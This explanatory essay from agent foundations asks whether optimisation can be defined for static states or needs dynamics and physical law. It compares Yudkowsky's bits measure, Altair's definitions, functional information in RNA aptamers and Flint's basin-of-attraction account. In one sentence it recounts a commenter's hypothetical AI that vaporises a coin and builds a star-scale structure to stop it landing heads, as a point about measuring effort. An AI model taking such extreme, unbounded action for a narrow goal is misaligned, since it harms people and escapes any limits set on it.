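# Can optimisation be defined for static systems, and does it depend on dynamics or physical law?

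## Four meanings of "static" and the terms the question needs

Optimisation ordinarily means making something as good as possible by some criterion, such as finding the shortest route, the lightest bridge that will carry the load, or the lowest value of a function. The word has a broader meaning in agent foundations, a field that seeks formal foundations for understanding agents, including powerful AI systems. *Optimization*, a wiki page from Dovetail, a research group in that field, describes it as whatever "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space". In this sense, even a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is optimising, though in a very simple way.

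Suppose someone releases the ball on the slope. It rolls down, overshoots, rolls back, and friction brings it to rest at the lowest point. If nudged, it returns. Now suppose all we have is a photograph of the ball at the bottom. Nothing in the photograph moves, and it is not obvious what in it could be called optimisation. Perhaps the ball's position could, since no lower position was available and one chosen at random would seldom be the lowest. Or perhaps the optimisation was the rolling, and the photograph shows only where it ended.

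Whether optimisation depends on dynamics varies with the definition. Alex Flint's definition requires a system that tends to move from a broad set of states to a smaller target set despite perturbations. Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes it, needs only an outcome, a ranking of outcomes and the probability of getting one at least as good by default.

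Dovetail's *Defining optimization* says that there is no currently accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it. In *About this wiki*, Altair explains that he initially wrote all of the Dovetail wiki, and asks readers to take its claims about optimisation as opinion. A respondent in a short forum exchange, *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, also calls the definition of an optimiser an open research question. The terms below are therefore provisional. Most come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where usage is fairly firm, and a few come from Altair and are less firmly established.

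### The ball in a valley, in exact terms

A *state* is a complete description of a system at one moment, and the *state space* is the set of all such descriptions. The photograph doesn't show a full state, because a ball at rest at the bottom and a ball crossing the bottom at speed look the same in a sharp picture but are in different places a second later. A full state of the ball has to include its position and velocity, and the shape of the ground if that might change.

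A *law*, or update rule, gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, from the present one. A state space together with a law is a *dynamical system*, and the sequence of states it passes through is a *trajectory*. In Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* the law is deterministic, so each state has exactly one future.

A toy version makes the remaining terms easy to check. Let the valley be a groove with seven notches, numbered −3 to 3, with notch 0 at the bottom, and let the ball creep so slowly that its velocity doesn't matter. The law f moves the ball one notch nearer to 0 at each step and leaves it at 0 once it is there:

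f(x) = x − 1 if x > 0, f(x) = x + 1 if x < 0, f(0) = 0.

From notch 3, the trajectory is 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, and so on. Notch 0 is a *fixed point*, a state that the law sends to itself.

It is also an *attractor*, a stronger property. MathWorld's *Attractor* describes one as a set of states that the dynamics leave invariant and that nearby states approach over time. The states that approach it make up its *basin of attraction*. Complexity Explorer's *basin of attraction* compares this to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs toward the lowest point. More precisely, in John Milnor's lecture notes, *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a state x belongs to the basin of a set A if, for every neighbourhood of A, however small, the trajectory from x stays inside that neighbourhood from some step onward. In the groove, all seven notches belong to the basin of notch 0.

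Fixed points and attractors need separate names because not every fixed point is an attractor. A ball balanced on the crest between two valleys stays there if left alone, but almost any disturbance sends it down one side or the other. Milnor (1985) requires that the states drawn to an attractor have strictly positive measure, which means roughly that a state picked at random has some chance of being among them. The starting states from which a ball would come to rest exactly on the crest have measure zero, so the crest is not an attractor. Without friction, a ball rolling in a valley goes back and forth for ever, and MathWorld notes that conservative systems, which lose no energy, have no attractors.

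Calling the bottom of the valley *better* than the slope requires an *ordering*, a ranking of the states from worse to better by some criterion. The ordering in Altair's draft covers every pair of states and allows ties. If lower is better, notch 0 ranks first in the groove, notches 2 and −2 tie, and the two ends tie for last. An ordering doesn't require the ball to want anything, and Altair avoids the phrase "preference ordering" because it suggests an agent who holds the preference.

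Altair also says that a state's prospects should not affect its ranking. In his example, a rocket on an imaginary planet, Dynasys, is meant to carry a rock sample back to Earth, and the criterion is whether the sample is safely on Earth. A state in which the sample is in a working rocket before launch ranks no higher than one in which the sample has blown up, because in neither state is it on Earth. He calls the degree to which a state is optimised a "timeless, static feature" of that state.

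Whatever a system does, someone can afterwards choose an ordering that ranks the actual result highest. By that ordering, a ball stuck halfway down was "optimising" for exactly that spot. Dovetail doesn't think this problem seriously threatens a definition of optimisation, but does think a good definition has to resolve it.

The last term is the *reference distribution*, the set of state probabilities used to judge how surprising an outcome is. If every notch is equally likely, the chance of finding the ball at the bottom is one in seven. If the distribution instead describes where a ball placed at random will be after three steps of the law, the chance is one. Altair's draft converts such probabilities into bits by taking minus log2 of the chance of a state at least as high in the ordering, which for the same photograph gives about 2.8 bits in the first case and 0 in the second.

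Altair meets the problem in his own example, where space probes land on the planet Dynasys and roll together at the bottoms of its craters. Someone who knows about the craters would expect the clustering. It is surprising only relative to the other landscapes the planet might have had. He concludes that there isn't always an objective way to measure optimisation, because the number depends on what one chooses to measure against. Milnor's definition of an attractor also needs a measure over states, but he remarks that the particular choice hardly matters, since he mostly needs to distinguish zero from more than zero. By contrast, a figure in bits depends on the exact total probability of the states ranked at least as high as the actual one.

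### What "static" can mean

When people claim that a static thing can or can't be optimising, they may be using "static" in any of four senses, and an example that fits one sense is often irrelevant to the others.

"Static" may mean a mathematical problem with no time in it, such as finding the x at which the height of the valley, h(x), is least. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) gives the standard form, which has variables x, an objective function f, constraints, and a solution space X of allowed alternatives. The task is to optimise f(x) over all x in X. Solving the problem takes time, often with several rounds of checking and refinement, but the location of the curve's lowest point doesn't depend on whether anyone looks for it.

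Even an "optimizer" can be timeless in this way. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a "Boltzmann optimizer", which takes a finite set of states and returns a probability distribution over them. When its optimising power is 0, it returns the initial distribution. In the paper's example, when the power is 10, only the highest-valued state has a higher probability than in the initial distribution. The power is a setting, and changing it from 0 to 10 gives a different distribution. Unlike the ball on the slope, which rolls to the bottom, the first distribution doesn't develop into the second over time.

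"Static" may also mean a single state considered without its law, as the photograph would be if it recorded velocity. The state is static because the observer has left out the law, so a state of a ball in mid-roll is as static as a state of a ball at rest. Once a deterministic law is restored, the same state fixes the ball's entire future. This is why Altair can list among the problems in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) whether one can effectively determine from a single state that it will lead to optimisation later.

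The ball at rest at the bottom of the valley is static in another way, because its law is operating but nothing changes. Its trajectory is 0, 0, 0, and so on forever. For this ball, unlike the photograph, there is a definite answer to what would happen after a push. A ball in a valley, a ball on a level table and a ball balanced on a crest can all have the same history of staying still, but after a push the first returns, the second stops wherever the push leaves it, and the third rolls away. In the extreme case, a world has only one state, which its law maps to itself. That world is still a dynamical system, but it has no other state for a push to move it to.

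Finally, "static" may describe a whole history regarded as one object. The history of the ball's descent can be shown as a row of film frames or as a curve of height against time. The frames differ from one another, so the history contains change, but the row as a whole doesn't change. Someone who calls the history static and someone who calls it dynamic may therefore agree on every fact about the ball. Treating whole histories as objects also lets us rank complete paths, not only individual states.

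### What a definition might take from a law

The phrase "depends on physics" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to how a definition of optimisation is worded, what the definition counts as optimisation, or what happens in a given world.

A definition is independent of law in its wording if someone can state it without naming a law. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) starts from a set of world states, a total ordering over them, and an update function that takes each world state to the next. Optimisation then means that the function reliably moves the world up the ordering. This definition needs some law but doesn't name a particular one, so the update function could come from gravity or the rules of a board game. A definition that scores one state by its rank needs no update function. It may still depend on a law indirectly, if the reference distribution comes from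 what the law tends to produce, as with the groove after three steps.

A definition that names no law can still give verdicts that change with the law. We can keep the seven notches and still count lower as better, but replace f with a law that moves the ball one notch *away* from 0 at each step until it reaches an end (a ball exactly at 0 stays there). A ball that starts at notch 1 now goes 1, 2, 3, 3, getting worse at each step until it stops. Judging by movement therefore gives the opposite verdict, while judging a photograph of the ball at notch 0 by its rank, with all notches equally likely, gives one in seven under either law.

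A further question is whether, and how readily, optimisation arises under a given law. The answer depends on the world being considered, and it requires a definition of optimisation first. For example, a ball in a valley settles only if there is friction, however one words the definition of settling. In his agenda, Altair asks whether particular properties of our universe, such as locality, the conservation of energy and the non-decrease of entropy, would help in building a richer theory of optimisation. He also calls the study of dynamical systems "arguably" the study of all possible universes. These remarks are compatible, because a definition might apply to every possible universe even if optimisation occurs in hardly any of them.

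### Optimised, optimising, optimiser

Three related words remain, and much of the confusion over the photograph comes from sliding between them.

*Optimised* describes a state that ranks high in some ordering, while *optimising* describes a system over time. Dovetail defines an optimising system as one, "dynamical or otherwise", whose trajectory goes up a given ordering. "Or otherwise" seems to allow systems without a law, but the definition still requires a trajectory, which is a sequence of states. A state can be optimised without any optimising, as when someone drops the ball and it happens to land at the bottom. Conversely, a ball at notch 3 that has just begun to roll is part of an optimising system, although its state ranks last.

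In the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair relies on much the same distinction. A commenter objected that if optimisation is a matter of surprise, nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. Altair replied that optimisation is defined as a system's state moving up an ordering, and that bits measure how much of it is happening, much as length measures an object without being what makes it an object. This answers the objection to the definition, but the number of bits still depends on the observer's knowledge as much as before. Another commenter later argued that finding the right default distribution is nearly the whole problem.

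An *optimiser* is a thing that does the optimising, but in Dovetail's *Optimizer* Altair warns against assuming that every optimising system contains one. Where states have a notion of location, he proposes a test that compares two states differing only in one region. If one leads to an optimising trajectory and the other doesn't, that is good evidence that the optimisation belongs to the region. For example, a robot that pushes a ball across a level floor to a chalk mark is an optimiser by this test, because the ball would stay where it is if the robot were replaced with a heap of scrap metal. If the shape of the ground is part of the state, the slope of the valley would also be an optimiser, because the ball wouldn't roll if the slope were flattened, but few people would want to call it one. Altair also questions whether the test is sufficient. He suggests that one could construct a system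 in which changing any single part leads to optimisation and changing any larger collection of parts doesn't.

*Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) draws another distinction, between a system that solves a formal optimisation problem and one that pushes its environment in some direction. A linear program solver, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear function under linear constraints, is an optimizer in the first sense, but there is no reason to expect its output to push the world in any direction. A simple learning agent that looks up its next action in a table may come to push its environment quite systematically without running an optimisation algorithm.

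## A finished object: coin tosses, a bicycle and an RNA molecule

The case for defining optimisation without dynamics is strongest for finished objects. Three coins lying heads up on a table and a completed bicycle both look better arranged than they had to be. It seems possible to say so without knowing how they got that way or what will happen to them next.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) turns this impression into a number. His method requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a measure over them, which can be a simple count if there are finitely many. In that case, we divide the number of outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one by the total number of outcomes. This gives the chance that a random pick would do at least as well. Because such chances can be tiny (a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters would not produce a play nearly as good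 as Shakespeare's), Yudkowsky takes the base-two logarithm of one over the chance and calls the result optimisation power, measured in bits.

Altair's draft gives a more general version, in which P can be any reference distribution over the states:

A(x) = −log2 P(states ranked at least as high as x).

He calls A(x) the *absolute optimisation* of the state x. Each additional bit halves the probability of a state ranking at or above x, so a state at the 50th percentile has one bit and a state at the 75th has two. His worked example is three fair coins. The eight equally likely outcomes are ordered by the number of heads, so many of them tie.

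| Heads | Outcomes at least as good | Absolute optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 3 bits |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 7 of 8 | about 0.19 bits |
| 0 | 8 of 8 | 0 bits |

The third head adds more to the score than the first two together, because only one of the eight outcomes has three heads. The zero point is a bit odd, though. If we toss the coins and never touch them again, the score averages about 0.82 bits, even though nobody has tried to get heads. Altair is uneasy about this too. He would have expected the average state to score zero and the worst state to score below zero. He compares absolute optimisation to voltage, where engineers pick a zero point for convenience and only differences matter.

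Altair defines the *relative optimisation* between two states as the absolute optimisation of the later state minus that of the earlier one, with the same reference distribution for both. Turning over one tail adds 0.19 bits if there were no heads before, 0.81 bits if there was one, and 2 bits if there were two. Leaving the coins alone adds nothing. Altair holds that a state's rank is a timeless feature of it, which is compatible with his expectation that relative optimisation is the quantity people will usually care about. The two quantities differ for the bicycle. After a winter in a dry shed, it has as much absolute optimisation as it had in autumn, but its relative optimisation over the winter is zero.

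Neither formula includes a law. Even relative optimisation requires only a second state and the information that it came later, not the rule that led from the first state to the second.

### What makes a bicycle a good arrangement

A toy version of the bicycle has 20 parts and 20 places to put them, and only one assignment gives a bicycle that works. There are 20! assignments, about 2.4 × 10^18, so the working one scores about 61 bits. If the two tyres are identical and can change places, two assignments work and the score drops by one bit. Real parts can lie at any angle and distance from one another, so the true space is far larger, and nobody can count the rideable arrangements in it. Yudkowsky concedes that exact figures can't be calculated for the vast majority of real problems, and offers the measure as a standard to think with. That is enough for the bicycle, because rideable arrangements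 are an extremely small share of the whole however one counts them.

The ordering of arrangements can depend on physical law. We could rank them by geometry alone, according to how closely they match a drawing, but people value a bicycle because it can be ridden. Whether it can be ridden depends on what *would* happen if someone sat on it and pushed the pedals, and so on gravity, the stiffness of steel and the friction between tyre and road. In a world without friction, the same arrangement would be no better for getting to work than the heap of parts.

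Yudkowsky says that we can call a Toyota Corolla an "optimized" object if we can measure how useful it is for the things we ultimately want. Altair's rule against ranking states by what they are likely to lead to makes this harder. If the criterion is that the rider has arrived, a bicycle in the shed ranks no higher than a heap of parts. We can avoid this by making "can be ridden" the criterion. The bicycle in the shed already has that property, but which arrangements of parts have it depends on the laws of the world. So the ordering we put into the formula often depends on dynamics, even though the formula doesn't mention them.

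### Functional information

Biologists use the same formula. Hazen and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, take it from the biochemist Jack Szostak, who introduced it in 2003 as a measure of the complexity of molecules such as RNA. Let E be how well some configuration performs a chosen function, and let F(E) be the fraction of all possible configurations that perform it at least that well. The *functional information* is

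I(E) = −log2 F(E).

This is absolute optimisation with function as the ordering and, in the simplest case, equal probabilities for all configurations. The worst configuration scores zero. A single best configuration out of N scores log2 N. If no configuration can perform the function, the quantity is undefined, however intricate the configurations are.

Their first example is a ten-letter message meant to bring the fire brigade to a house on the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and so might a few misspellings. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible strings would work, which gives about 37 bits (the paper prints 36). This figure depends on the other strings that someone could have sent and on the fire brigade reading English, as well as on the string itself.

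Hazen and colleagues also tried a case very close to the three coins, in which the "function" is the number of 1s in a string of 100 random digits. Functional information rises along a smooth curve to its maximum at a hundred 1s. They then used Avida, a platform for small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, to generate ten million random programs of 300 instructions each, and counted how often each program carried out one particular logical operation. This curve had breaks, and those between 48 and 49 executions and between 58 and 59 appeared every time they repeated the experiment. They explain the breaks by proposing several separate families of solutions, each with its own maximum performance, so that a whole family drops out of the count once the required performance exceeds its maximum. They leave open whether such steps are common or peculiar to Avida. If they are common,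 one could distinguish a task whose parts have to work together from a simple count by looking at the whole set of configurations, without knowing their history.

Laboratory measurements exist for RNA. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, and it folds into a shape that depends on their sequence. Some RNAs, called aptamers, fold into shapes that bind a particular small molecule. Carothers and Szostak (2006), in *In Vitro Selection of Functional Oligonucleotides and the Origins of Biochemical Activity*, describe how to find them. Chemists pour up to about 10^16 different random sequences over a column that holds the target molecule. Most of the RNA washes through. The chemists collect and copy what sticks, then repeat the cycle until most of the RNA binds the target.

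Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, compared eleven aptamers for GTP, a small molecule that cells use to build RNA and as a source of energy. They measured how tightly each aptamer binds GTP and how much information it takes to specify its structure. Roughly, a position that must hold one particular nucleotide out of four adds 2 bits, a position that can hold either of two adds 1 bit, and a position that can hold any of the four adds none. They found that a structure that binds ten times more tightly needs about 10 more bits, which is equivalent to fixing five more nucleotides and makes the structure about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences. Two RNAs that join other RNA strands together showed a similar relation.

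The data cover a wide range for such a small set. In *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP*, Carothers, Davis and colleagues report dissociation constants (roughly, the concentration of GTP at which half of the RNA has a GTP bound to it) from 8 micromolar for the weakest aptamer to 9 nanomolar for the tightest, a factor of almost 900. Still, ten bits per tenfold gain is a rule of thumb drawn from eleven molecules. The same paper compares one of the GTP aptamers with an aptamer for ATP, a close relative of GTP. The GTP aptamer binds its target about 80 times more tightly, so the rule predicts about 19 extra bits, but the difference is only about 10 (roughly 45 against 35). The rule wasn't meant to cover different targets, so this doesn't refute it, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

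The bit counts are also less certain than they look. *RNACompress*, a paper on measuring the complexity of RNA structures by compressing them, notes that the 2004 study found the information in stems ambiguous and offered three ways to compute it. Stems are the stretches where the chain pairs up with itself. It mostly matters that the two sides match, so the number of bits depends on which matches one accepts. If only the four standard pairings count, out of 16 possible pairs of nucleotides, each pair contributes 2 bits. If the two looser pairings between G and U also count, it contributes about 1.4. The 2004 study also measured the information in each structure, whereas functional information is based on every sequence that binds at least as well, whatever its structure. Including sequences with other structures could only lower the figure.

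As with the bicycle, the ordering depends a good deal on physics. Binding strength is a balance between GTP molecules attaching to the RNA and coming loose, and the GTP aptamer in the structural study binds best only with enough magnesium in the solution. Carothers and colleagues conclude that much of the aptamer's extra information helps hold the RNA in shape rather than adding contacts with GTP. The sequence is a static list of letters, but it ranks high because of how the molecule behaves in salty water.

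*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) makes the ordering depend even more on dynamics. It extends functional information to nonliving things such as sand dunes, and suggests scoring a dune by the smallest perturbation that would disrupt it. The 2007 paper had scored rippled sand by how much energy the flow over it dissipates. Both are legitimate functions, and the same sand may rank quite differently under them. The formula still takes a single state, but ranking that state under the 2023 function requires knowing how it would respond to a perturbation.

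### How much the number depends on our choices

As with the ball in the groove, the score depends on the reference distribution. Three heads score 3 bits only if the coins are fair. They score less than half a bit if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, and zero if the coins have heads on both sides.

Yudkowsky describes the reference probabilities as those that would hold "in the absence of optimization". This is a sensible guide for someone who already knows what optimisation is, but it is circular as part of a definition, because we'd have to know which processes count as optimisation before we could exclude them. For the bicycle, we would exclude the mechanic and the factory, but it isn't clear whether we should also exclude the natural selection that shaped the rubber tree. Altair avoids this circularity by letting the user choose the distribution.

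*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests the more principled choice of putting a do-nothing agent into the environment and seeing how probable each state becomes at each time step. This works well for a heap of bicycle parts, because parts that nobody touches stay in a heap, so a bicycle an hour later would be very improbable. But if we start the clock when the bicycle is already finished, the do-nothing agent leaves a bicycle, and the score is zero. This choice also reintroduces a law, because we need one to compute what happens by default.

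The number of bits also depends on the size of the search space. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that finding a program to compress the human genome is probably no harder when searching all programs under ten gigabytes than when searching all those under one. But if every program is equally likely, good programs make up a far smaller fraction of the larger space, so a solution scores many more bits.

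The way we rank tied outcomes also changes the score. Suppose we decide that, among the outcomes with two heads, we like heads-heads-tails best. Then only that outcome and three heads rank at least as high, so its score rises from 1 bit to 2. With this freedom to choose the ranking, anyone could declare the actual outcome the target. Yudkowsky raises this problem with 30 coin tosses that give a random-looking string, which for all we know a mind might have wanted. His answer is to count the bits needed to describe the target. "All heads" is a short description that accounts for 30 tosses, but a random string takes about 30 bits to write down as a goal, so we gain nothing by supposing that someone wanted it.

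*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* raises a more basic objection: an ordering shows which of two states is better, but not by how much. This is a problem when results are uncertain. To put its example in terms of coins, suppose one person's method gives three heads half the time and one head the other half, while another person's gives two heads 99 times in 100 and no heads otherwise. The ordering doesn't determine which method is better. We can turn the ranks into bits and take averages, and with fair coins the first method wins, by 1.60 bits to 0.99. But suppose the reference chances of three, two, one and no heads were 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, as they might be if the coins influenced one another. Now the second method wins, by 1.98 bits to 1.71. The order of preference is the same in both cases. Only the chances of each result when nobody interferes have changed, and it's hard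 to see why those should decide how good the results are.

In the same paper, the time at which the world is assessed is another free parameter, since a world can be in a fine state on Tuesday and a terrible one on Wednesday. These objections are serious for anyone who wants to compare agents, which is the paper's aim. They matter less for the finished bicycle, which has one state and one place in the ordering. The bits measure how rare states at or above a given rank are, and the objections do rule out reading them as an amount of goodness, by which a 60-bit object would be twice as good as a 30-bit one.

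They don't measure effort either. One of Yudkowsky's commenters imagines an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from coming up heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its efforts to make sure the coin is gone, and all this scores slightly less than one bit. Another commenter compares two tasks that involve producing ten million binary digits. If no two neighbouring digits may differ, only two strings qualify, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code will produce it. If the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song, far more strings qualify, so a solution scores fewer bits for what looks like much harder work. Yudkowsky replies that the first task only seems easy because we see the short program at once. It would be the harder task for someone who could only try random strings and be told whether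 they passed. That is fair, but it also confirms that the measure compares an outcome with random picking, regardless of how anyone reached it.

### Luck, selection and the object's past

Yudkowsky says that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimisation process behind them. Suppose we think someone may have set out the three coins by hand, and that this person would certainly have chosen three heads. Chance gives three heads one time in eight, so seeing three heads multiplies the odds that someone arranged them by eight, which is 2^3 for the 3 bits. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 before, they are now 8 to 1,000, and chance is still much more likely. The bicycle's 61 bits would multiply the odds by 2^61, enough to outweigh almost any initial doubt.

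This only works because the imagined arranger always gets the best result. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objects that the measure makes it easy to commit the fallacy behind p-values, which report how often chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the *actual* outcome is with an optimiser and without one. If we know that any optimiser around would reach at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. Similarly, in the coin example, two heads score 1 bit but prove that our infallible arranger was not at work.

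Chance does sometimes do that well. If 1,024 people each toss ten coins, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them gets ten heads. A photograph of those ten heads scores 10 bits, the same as a photograph of ten coins that somebody turned heads up one by one. Another commenter complains that the formula leaves out the number of trials, which couldn't be determined from a single state anyway.

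Whether this is a flaw depends on what the measure is for. If it is meant to measure how optimised a state is, the lucky coins and the arranged coins should get the same score, because they are in the same state. But a high score does not establish that anything optimised the state. To establish that, we need a view about what processes could have produced the state and how many chances they had.

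The RNA experiments give a less artificial example of the lucky throw. The GTP aptamer with about 45 bits has a structure that occurs about once in 3.5 × 10^13 random sequences, so a library of 10^16 should contain nearly 300 such molecules before any selection. Selection then removed the other molecules and copied these. No one could tell from the sequence of a single such molecule whether it came from the tube before or after the experiment.

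Selection changes the makeup of the tube as a whole, where binders are a tiny minority beforehand and dominate afterwards. If we draw a thousand molecules and every one has the 45-bit structure, the draw scores 45,000 bits against independent random synthesis, and no library is large enough for that to happen by luck. So a static sample can be excellent evidence of past selection, provided it shows abundance as well as quality. It doesn't show how good selection could get, though. Carothers and Szostak explain that selection typically turns up the simplest structure that survives the test, because simple structures are the most common in the library. Different laboratories kept finding the same ATP aptamer over several years. A new and apparently more complex one appeared only when experimenters selected for RNA that could also distinguish ATP from a similar molecule, AMP.

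Even the score of a single aptamer depends on the starting library. In the GTP experiments, half of the library was only partly random, because the chemists had built in a stem and loop that they expected to help. Carothers and colleagues report that seven of the eleven aptamers came from that half, including the four that bind most tightly. The stem and loop add to the score when the aptamers are compared with purely random sequences, but they add less when the comparison is with the library actually used, because the chemists had already designed them into half of it.

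Assembly theory is a more recent attempt to infer selection from an object, and it also relies on abundance. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* (Schwalbe, Wachtveitl and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the ways to quantify emergence. A molecule's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps that could build it, when any piece already made can be reused. With letters, ABABABAB takes three joins (AB, then ABAB, then the whole), while a string of eight different letters takes seven. Marshall and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a molecule with an index of about 15 or more, present in many copies, is a sign of life. Of the samples they tested by mass spectrometry, only material from living things scored above that level.

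This test is attractive because nobody has to name a function or choose a reference distribution. But in 2024 Hazen and colleagues calculated indices above 15 for clusters of atoms that form in water, without any living thing, as certain rare minerals develop. Exceeding the threshold therefore can't be a sure sign of life on its own. The minerals are rather like the coin with two heads. Yudkowsky remarks that we don't need to say a coin that always lands heads *wants* to, because we can just say that it always does. Similarly, where the laws of chemistry favour an intricate arrangement, it may form repeatedly although nothing selected it, and we can't tell from the arrangement alone whether that is so.

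A second photograph doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the first shows one head and the second, taken a minute later, shows three. The relative optimisation is 2.8 bits. Someone may have turned over the two tails, or tossed all three coins again. Turning over tails would have produced three heads from any starting position, whereas tossing all three coins would have done so one time in eight. Flint's definition depends on this kind of difference, which concerns starting positions that appear in neither photograph.

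## A program that finds a minimum, step by step or in one step

Photographs of the coins can't show what would have happened from a different starting position, but we can find this out for a computer program by starting it somewhere else or interfering while it runs. Alex Flint does this with a program that computes the square root of two in *The ground of optimization* (2020), which defines optimisation by dynamics.

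The program gets there by minimising the function

f(x) = (x² − 2)²,

which is zero when x² = 2 and positive everywhere else. It uses gradient descent, a method that works out the slope of the function at the current estimate and moves the estimate a little way downhill. The slope is 4x(x² − 2) and Flint's step size is 0.001, so each pass through the program's loop replaces x with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

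At the starting estimate of 1, the slope is −4, and the next estimate is 1.004. After roughly 1,300 passes, the slope's magnitude is below 10^−8, and the program stops within a billionth of √2.

Now suppose someone pauses the program halfway and overwrites the current estimate with 3. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and the program goes on to approach √2 from above. Flint points out that this is unusual, because overwriting a variable in most running programs makes no difference, crashes the program or produces a wrong answer. Here it changes every later estimate, and perhaps the number of passes, but the estimates still end up at √2. Flint says the final answer will be identical to the last bit if the program runs until it reaches the limit of the machine's precision. His code stops a little before that, so answers reached from below and from above differ, but only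 in the ninth decimal place.

The range of estimates from which the program can reach √2 matters more. With this step size, any estimate between 0 and about 15.8 leads to √2, but some others don't, so Flint is wrong to say that the first estimate can be any number. At 0, the top of a hump between two valleys, the slope is zero, so the program stops at once with the wrong answer. From −1 it goes to −√2. If someone overwrites the estimate with 100, the next one is about −3,899, and the numbers then grow until the computer can't hold them. This doesn't damage Flint's definition, because he says that every basin has a rim. But the basin depends on the program as well as the function, because a different step size would move the rim.

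### What Flint's definition requires

Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to evolve towards one of a set of target configurations (called states so far) from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must also keep tending towards the same target set when perturbed. In the program, the target is the state with √2 in the memory cell that holds the estimate, the basin includes the states with other suitable estimates there, and the perturbation is a change made with the debugger.

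Flint means the definition to cover far more than software. He imagines builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to build. Left alone, the chamber tends towards a state with a finished house in it. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders put them back the next day. Billiard balls on a table also come to rest in some arrangement, but nudging one of them early on leads to a different arrangement, so the table isn't an optimising system. Neither is a satellite, because a push puts it in a new orbit and it doesn't tend to return to the old one.

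A reviewer of the post argues that the part about perturbations is redundant. If a perturbation leaves the system inside the basin, the system will by definition still reach the target, and if it pushes the system out, the definition doesn't require it to reach the target. The reviewer is right about the logic, and adds that without this part the definition describes an attractor in dynamical systems theory, a connection Flint also makes. But the part about perturbations is still useful in practice, because we rarely know the extent of the basin and we find it by perturbing the system.

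One of Flint's three measures of an optimising system is *robustness*, which covers the number of dimensions along which we can perturb the system and the size of the perturbations it can absorb. The square-root program is robust to changes in the current estimate but not to changes in the step size, because the estimate never moves again if someone sets the step size to zero. Robustness comes in degrees. A ball rolling down a valley stops at a barrier, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. Flint therefore counts the ball alone as a weak case of optimisation and the ball with the robot as a stronger one.

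*Duality* is the extent to which we can separate the part of a system that does the optimising from the part that it optimises. In the program, the code and processor optimise the estimate. Systems that divide in this way often tolerate changes to the part being optimised but are fragile to changes in the part that optimises it. A robot that carries a vase across a room may cope well if we move the vase, but changing a single bit in the robot's memory could disable it. Flint thinks that many systems, including trees, don't divide in this way. A person who works to make money would earn nothing without a liver, but Flint sees no answer to whether the liver is the part optimising for income. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting".

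A system is *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimising system. If we change the 2 that the program subtracts from x² to a 3, it finds √3 just as reliably. A change that small usually can't retarget a ball in a valley, because we'd have to move a lot of earth to change where the ball settles.

Flint says his definition differs from Yudkowsky's in two ways. It covers whole systems, without assuming that something outside the object has optimised it, and it focuses mainly on robustness rather than the improbability of the result. As with the lucky coins, a random number generator that happens to print 1.41421356 scores as many bits on Yudkowsky's measure as gradient descent would for the same result. But the generator will almost certainly print something else on its next run, so only the descent program is an optimising system by Flint's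 definition.

The change of approach also loses the scale that, as the reviewer notes, bits provide. A state is either in the target set or outside it. Estimates of 1.414 and 1.5 are both outside, so the target set alone doesn't tell us that 1.414 is better. To say that a system is moving *towards* its target, we need a measure of distance or an ordering of the states. One commenter asked why we'd also need a sharp line between target states and the rest if we already have an ordering.

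### A minimum found by algebra

Another commenter under Flint's post raised the main objection, that the definition "inherently requires time". It needs at least an initial state and a final state in the same state space, so that the system can move into the target set from outside it. But many procedures that people call optimisation don't go through a series of better and better states. The commenter's first example was a program that minimises a convex function, one shaped like a single bowl, by deriving a formula for its slope and solving for the point where the slope is zero.

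For a quadratic ax² + bx + c with a greater than zero, the slope is 2ax + b, so the minimum is at

x = −b / 2a.

For x² − 14x this gives 7. The method needs no initial guess and doesn't improve an answer step by step. *1. Optimization* likewise says that we don't need an algorithm to maximise a function if algebra gives an explicit solution. It adds that explicit solutions exist only for some well-behaved functions, such as quadratics.

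Flint asked why the need for time should count as an objection. The objector answered that neither the usual statement of the problem, "maximise f(x)", nor the intuitive idea of making something big involves time, so it would be very surprising if a definition had to include it. The objector is certainly right that neither involves time. Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, says that x* solves the problem if f(x) ≤ f(x*) for every allowed x, which only compares values.

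Osborne defines what it is for a point to be *optimised*, whereas Flint asks what it is for a physical system to be *optimising*. He insists on treating even a computer running gradient descent as a physical object whose states are the arrangements of its atoms, so that we don't end up studying some inert part that something else is optimising. Given that approach, it isn't strange that time appears in Flint's definition. The algebraic solver is the objector's strongest evidence because it is a physical system too.

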